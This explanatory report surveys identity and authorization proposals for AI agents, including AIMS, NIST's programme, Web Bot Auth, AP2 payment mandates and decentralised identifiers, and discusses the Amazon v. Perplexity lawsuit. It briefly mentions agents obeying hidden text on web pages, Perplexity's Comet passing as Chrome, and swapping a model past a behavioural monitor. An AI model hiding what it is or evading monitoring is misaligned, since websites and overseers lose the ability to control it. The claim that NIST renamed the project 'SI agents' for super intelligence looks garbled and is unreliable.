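A supporter of a new protocol could reply that AIMS isn't as complete as this suggests. Lombardo himself lists four further drafts that came out of the work, covering approval during a task, tokens with limits for agents, access across company boundaries and security events. Vendors would have to implement each one, perhaps inconsistently. A single protocol designed for agents might be simpler than OAuth with a dozen additions, and wouldn't have to assume a person with a browser is nearby.

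The argument for reusing standards is stronger inside one company. The company probably has an OAuth server already, knows its own agents, and can choose which additions to install. A new protocol is more useful when an agent approaches a system that has no record of it. Rosenberg and White's approach would keep the existing servers, but it is worth adding only if the company has a problem that the current OAuth flows don't solve. For the invoice agent, the most pressing problem is approval of changed bank accounts, and AIMS already has a draft for that.

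### The OpenID Foundation on deployment

The OpenID Foundation has described the problem but has not proposed a rival to AIMS. South's white paper for the foundation appeared in October 2025. Members of the foundation's group on AI and identity extended its analysis the following March, in response to a NIST request for information about securing agents (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026).

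In that submission, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says the gap is between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. Agents need detailed decisions about permissions, but the systems that should provide them are still maturing. For example, the invoice agent might ask for permission to pay one invoice to one account. If the payment system recognises only a general permission to schedule payments, the agent will get that or nothing.

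This is close to Lombardo's view, but its practical consequence differs. AIMS could fill much of the gap if the industry mainly lacks a guide to combining standards. But if the main problem is that vendors haven't built the standards into their products, a better guide will help only companies that can write their own software or persuade their vendors to change. The company in the invoice example should therefore find out what its payment system supports before it chooses a framework.

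### NIST's programme

NIST is trying to show how existing standards work for agents in practice. It opened the project on 5 February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues and asked for comments by 2 April. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, though NIST may add them later. The project therefore fits the invoice agent well, because the company it works for knows who built it.

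NIST has published a summary of the more than 600 responses on an online resource hub, where it now releases material and takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. It drew the topics of its August essay on old mistakes from the same responses, so commenters were evidently worried about ordinary failures of account management as well as problems specific to agents.

On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity. NIST's tenets are separate from the IETF's AIMS draft, although the two share a phrase in their names. Design tenets can help a company judge a product, but unlike a protocol, they don't give products a common message format.

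NIST hasn't yet committed to building a demonstration. According to the NCCoE's project page, the comments are a way to decide whether a demonstration or another kind of guidance would be more useful, and a draft project description is still to come. The page now uses "SI agents", short for super intelligence, for the same project that the concept paper describes using "AI agents", so a search for the project's documents should include both terms.

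### The invoice agent under these proposals

AIMS and the Workload Authorization Grant are specific enough to test on the invoice agent:

| Task | AIMS | Workload Authorization Grant | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent | Gives the program one stable identifier | Gives each agent on the platform a permanent ID | A register that links the agent to the finance manager |
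| Limit delegated authority | Uses OAuth to combine the clerk's authority with the agent's | Doesn't cover delegation | Permissions that match what the clerk asked for |
| Stop the agent | Works quickly if other systems subscribe to signals, and otherwise when tokens expire | Works when the last statement and token expire | Somebody with the power and time to suspend it |
| Reconstruct its acts | Records the agent, the user, the action and the decision | Lets other systems record the agent's ID | The invoice text, the account number and the running copy |

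Neither proposal requires an agent to have a human owner. This is understandable in a technical standard, since a payment system can check a signature but not whether a finance manager is monitoring the agent. However, a company could adopt either proposal in full and still have an agent that nobody is accountable for.

The fraudulent Alder payment would also pass the basic AIMS checks, because the draft leaves rules about changed bank accounts to the company's own policy.

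## Proposals for identifying agents to outsiders

Suppose the agent that buys a company's office supplies visits Alder Paper's web shop. Inside the company, every system accepts tokens from the same authorization server, and an administrator can look up the agent's owner. Alder didn't issue the agent's credential and can't look up its owner, suspend it or read its logs. The name "buying-agent" may not identify it either, since other customers may have a program with the same name. Frameworks such as AIMS can carry authority between two companies that already trust each other's servers, but a shop can't establish that trust with every visitor. The agent might also use an ordinary web browser and offer no proof of identity, in which case Alder may take it for a person.

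### Four claims an agent might prove

Alder might want to know whether the visitor is an agent, who runs it, whom it acts for and what it may do. If Alder knows the visitor is an agent, it can apply different rules, such as a limit on requests per minute. It needs the operator's name in case the agent malfunctions and loads the same page all night. It needs to know whom the agent acts for to send the bill, and what the agent may do to decide whether to accept an order for 1,000 boxes.

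The operator and the principal are the same when the company runs its own agent, but differ when a consumer uses a technology company's shopping agent. Proving one claim also does not necessarily prove another. For example, a signed order could prove that Alder's customer is the company without showing whether a person or a program placed the order.

It is much easier to prove that a visitor is an agent than that it isn't one. An honest agent can declare itself, and few people would want to falsely claim to be one. But a visitor who declares nothing may be a person or an agent.

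### Signed web requests

Browsers and other programs normally name themselves in a line of text called the user-agent string. Any program can send the string that Google's Chrome browser sends, so it proves nothing. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, adds a signature. For the buying agent it would work like this:

1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
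2. The agent signs each request to Alder with the private key and includes the address of that website.
3. Alder fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature and its expiry time.
4. Alder decides how to treat requests from that company.

The added lines might look like this, in simplified form:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.company.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
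                 created=1796652000; expires=1796652060;
                 keyid="k7Qm..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mT4x...:
```

The signature proves that whoever controls agents.company.example vouches for the request, so it supports the claim about who runs the agent. The tag marks the request as automated, but that is the operator's own statement. The request doesn't identify the clerk who wanted the paper or limit what the agent may buy.

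A domain name is also weak evidence of legal identity, because a fraudster can register a similar one for a few dollars and sign every request correctly. As with signed requests to the payment system, the agent has to guard against someone reusing a captured signature, because the signature above covers the name of Alder's server but not the page requested.

Companies already use the method. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has signed its web requests since 2025.

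### Signed payment mandates

For purchases, a shop cares less about who runs the agent than about whether the customer will later deny having ordered anything. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies, addresses this with mandates, which are signed records of what a customer has approved. If the clerk is at her desk, buying 100 boxes of paper at $25 each would go as follows:

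1. The agent asks Alder for the paper, and Alder signs a cart that lists the goods, the price and the delivery terms.
2. The clerk's device displays the cart on a screen that the agent's model doesn't control. She signs it with a key on the device, which creates a Cart Mandate.
3. A separate Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
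4. The bank decides whether to pay, and everyone keeps the signed records in case of a dispute.

If she won't be available, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand. It might allow the agent to buy A4 paper for up to $3,000 by Friday. If the agent then tried to order 1,000 boxes for $25,000, the order would exceed the mandate and Alder could refuse it. The agent could still buy 120 boxes by mistake, because they would cost exactly $3,000.

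Mandates therefore support the claims about whom the agent acts for and what it may do. But a shop's signature on a cart doesn't show that the shop is honest, and the clerk's signature doesn't prove that her employer lets her spend $2,500.

Blackburn and colleagues, whose company sells a rival system, focus on cases where an agent's signature is still valid but its sponsor has lost the authority to spend, or other purchases have used up the budget. Suppose the buying agent has $3,000 left and sends a $2,500 order to each of two shops at once. Each order is within the limit, and neither shop knows about the other order. Their design sets the money aside before it issues a single-use credential for one exact transaction, so the second order would fail. This requires a service that tracks all the buying company's spending, which a signed mandate alone doesn't provide.

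### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that an agent's software can derive from its own public key, without a registrar. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an October 2026 paper by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, describes how an issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. A public registry, usually a blockchain, stores the identifiers and a list of revoked credentials.

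If the company used this method, the buying agent would create a key pair, derive its DID and publish the public key in the registry. The company's bank could then sign a credential stating that this DID belongs to the company. The finance manager would sign a second credential allowing the agent to order up to $3,000 of office supplies until 31 December. When the agent visits Alder, it presents both credentials and signs a random number that Alder has just chosen, to prove that it holds the private key. Alder looks up the public keys, checks the signatures and dates, and confirms that nobody has revoked either credential.

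The DID alone shows only that the same key holder has come back, which proves none of the four claims. The credentials can support all four, but only if Alder trusts whoever signed them. A fraudster can create a DID for an invented bank and use it to sign credentials for an invented company.

Ramil and colleagues argue that email addresses and other names from a central registrar suit agents badly, because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. This is a fair objection to registering every copy centrally, but a less convincing argument that only DIDs will work, since a company could issue names under its own web domain just as quickly. And if somebody copies an agent along with its private key, both copies have the same DID.

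| Mechanism | It is an agent | Who runs it | Whom it acts for | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator declares it | Proves control of a web domain | No | No |
| AP2 mandates | The Payment Mandate declares it | Not the main purpose | Proves that the customer's key signed | Limits the purchase |
| DIDs with credentials | If a trusted issuer attests it | If a trusted issuer attests it | If the principal signed a delegation | If the delegation states it |

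### Layers A to D

The framework that Ramil and colleagues build on DIDs has four layers. Layer A, the algorithmic fingerprint, records the model's version and a hash of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Layer B, the behavioural fingerprint, records how the agent performs over time, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests. Layer C is the DID and its key. Layer D links the agent to a human owner and records what the owner has delegated to it.

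Alder can't tell from a hash which model is running, because the operator keeps the weights secret and could register one model while using another. Layer B is supposed to reveal such a swap. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the response time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A slow network could also trigger an alert, and an attacker might escape notice by choosing a replacement model of similar speed.

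A delegation credential in Layer D names the owner, the agent, the permitted action, and a start and end time. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days, but she can revoke the permission early. Because a large trade may already be under way when she revokes, the paper proposes that any trade over $10,000 wait for 64 blocks of the blockchain, about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so Alice must revoke within the first 44 blocks, or roughly nine minutes, to be sure of stopping the trade.

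The proof of this safeguard is less strict than the example. In the proof, any revocation that Alice submits before the wait ends counts as early enough. But a revocation submitted at block 50 becomes final at block 70, six blocks after the trade may go ahead, and the example describes this case as a race.

Ramil and colleagues prove three main theorems, and each depends heavily on its assumptions:

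- An attacker without an agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent. This follows from the security of digital signatures, and it doesn't cover a stolen key or a fraudster who registers thousands of new agents.
- The system detects a swapped model if the swap changes some monitored behaviour by more than the tolerance. Whether real swaps do so is an open question.
- A wallet controlled by a program on the blockchain carries out an action only if the delegation is valid at that time, provided that fewer than a third of the blockchain's computers are faulty. An agent that also had a company credit card could spend money outside the wallet.

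Everything else in the paper is a design. It names existing software that developers could use to build the system, but reports no implementation or experiment. It also separates humans from agents only by definition, which doesn't stop a program from registering as a human. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that Layer D can establish who is liable but can't make that person pay more than they locked up in advance.

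### "Know your agent" checks

A "know your agent" check would resemble the "know your customer" process, in which banks have to establish who their customers are. The checker would confirm that the agent's operator is a real person or company, link the operator to the agent's key, and examine the delegation from whoever the agent serves. The checker might also look at complaints about the agent's past behaviour. A signature from an unfamiliar web domain does not provide this information.

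Several kinds of company could check agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe a service from the identity-checking company Vouched that extends customer checks to autonomous software. HUMAN Security works on the website's side, using an agent's origin and delegation to judge whether it is authorised or a malicious bot. A payment network or the platform that hosts the agents could also check them, since it already knows some of the people involved. But Otsuka and colleagues find that the products in this market use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities, so an agent that passes one check may have to be checked again elsewhere.

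If the agent's operator pays for the check, the checker has a reason to be lenient, while Alder bears the loss from a bad decision. Making the checker pay part of that loss would help. But even an honest checker mostly examines the operator, so the check wouldn't stop a respectable company's agent from later obeying hidden text on a web page.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A US lawsuit has tested whether a shopping agent must identify itself. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon (2025) demanded in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and identify its agents openly, as Amazon's conditions of use require. Amazon sued four days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person,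 according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Both sides had commercial motives, since Amazon had launched its own shopping agents.

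In March 2026 a district judge called the case a close call but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, focused on the word "accesses" in the federal computer fraud statute. Comet's Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and the Assistant is her tool.

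The court also relied on a rule that judges should resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because most of it concerned a worse shopping experience or security risks that, according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce.

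The decision doesn't establish that agents may hide what they are. Smith treated the user-agent string as central to the dispute, but the court did not have to decide whether Perplexity should have used it to disclose the Assistant. The opinion leaves open other kinds of lawsuit, and cases in which a company has more control over its agent. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

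*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A contract claim bears more directly on disclosure, because Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves. But the customers agreed to those conditions, so Amazon may have to show why the conditions bind Perplexity.

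At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. The block suggests that a large website can sometimes detect an agent that hasn't declared itself, though at some expense, since Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to keep Comet out.

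In both disputes, Amazon knew whose account the agent was using. It wanted to know that the visitor was an agent, which would let it block the agent. An agent has little reason to identify itself if doing so gets it blocked. Requiring disclosure is easier to justify if the law treats it separately from whether a shop may refuse agents. An agent would have to identify itself when it places an order, and a shop would need a better reason than lost advertising to refuse it.

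### Objections to public registries

People can read most websites without giving a name. If every agent had to identify its user, asking an agent about a disease would leave a record that visiting a library wouldn't. Pseudonymous credentials would reduce this problem. An issuer would check the user's passport once and give her agent a different pseudonym for each website. Each website would learn that the issuer knows who she is but wouldn't learn her name, and two websites couldn't match their records by comparing pseudonyms. The issuer would reveal her name only after a court order.

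This protects her better from websites than from the issuer. The issuer's list would be valuable to thieves and to governments with weak courts. Splitting the list between two organisations, so that neither can identify her alone, would make abuse harder. Ramil and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement, such as that it has met a performance standard, without revealing the underlying data.

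Another way to protect anonymity is to require identification only when a lot is at stake. Alder could let any visitor read its price list, ask for a signed mandate before accepting an order, and require a verified company name before giving credit. Small requests can still add up, since ten thousand anonymous agents reading the price list could overload the shop. Limiting how fast unidentified visitors can load pages would prevent most of this without asking for their names.

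Whoever runs a registry could refuse a competitor's agents, raise fees or remove an agent at a government's request, which might shut that agent out of thousands of websites at once. Supporters of decentralised methods reply that no such registry is needed. With Web Bot Auth, each operator publishes its own keys, and nobody assigns decentralised identifiers (DIDs). But someone still decides which operators and issuers to trust. Cloudflare, which helped to design Web Bot Auth and protects a large share of the web, keeps its own list of verified bots. Competing lists, published criteria and a right of appeal would limit this power more reliably than a blockchain.

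Small developers may find it hard to get onto such lists. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the August ruling because it thinks big companies too often use the computer fraud law to bully newcomers. A registry could shut newcomers out without a lawsuit. Otsuka and colleagues name a "two-tiered web" as a risk of the OpenID Foundation's approach to agents. Websites could accept signatures from any domain, allow newcomers a few slow requests and raise the limit as they build a good record. A student could then run an agent for the price of a domain name, though shops that accept only a few well-known operators would still block it.

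Fees create a similar conflict. Ramil and colleagues rely on the cost of registering on a blockchain to stop attackers from creating agents in bulk. At $1 each, 10,000 fake agents would cost $10,000, which would deter a prankster but not a gang that expects to steal more. An honest platform that creates 10,000 short-lived agents a day would pay $10,000 every day.

The hardest objection to answer is that bad actors won't register, or will register with stolen documents. A reasonable reply for payments is that Alder can refuse any order that arrives without a valid mandate, whoever sent it, so the registry only needs to give honest agents a way to distinguish themselves. That reply is much weaker for an agent that posts insults or false reviews, since it can use an ordinary account and pretend to be a person. To keep such agents out, a website would have to make all visitors prove they are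 human, including those who have never used an agent.
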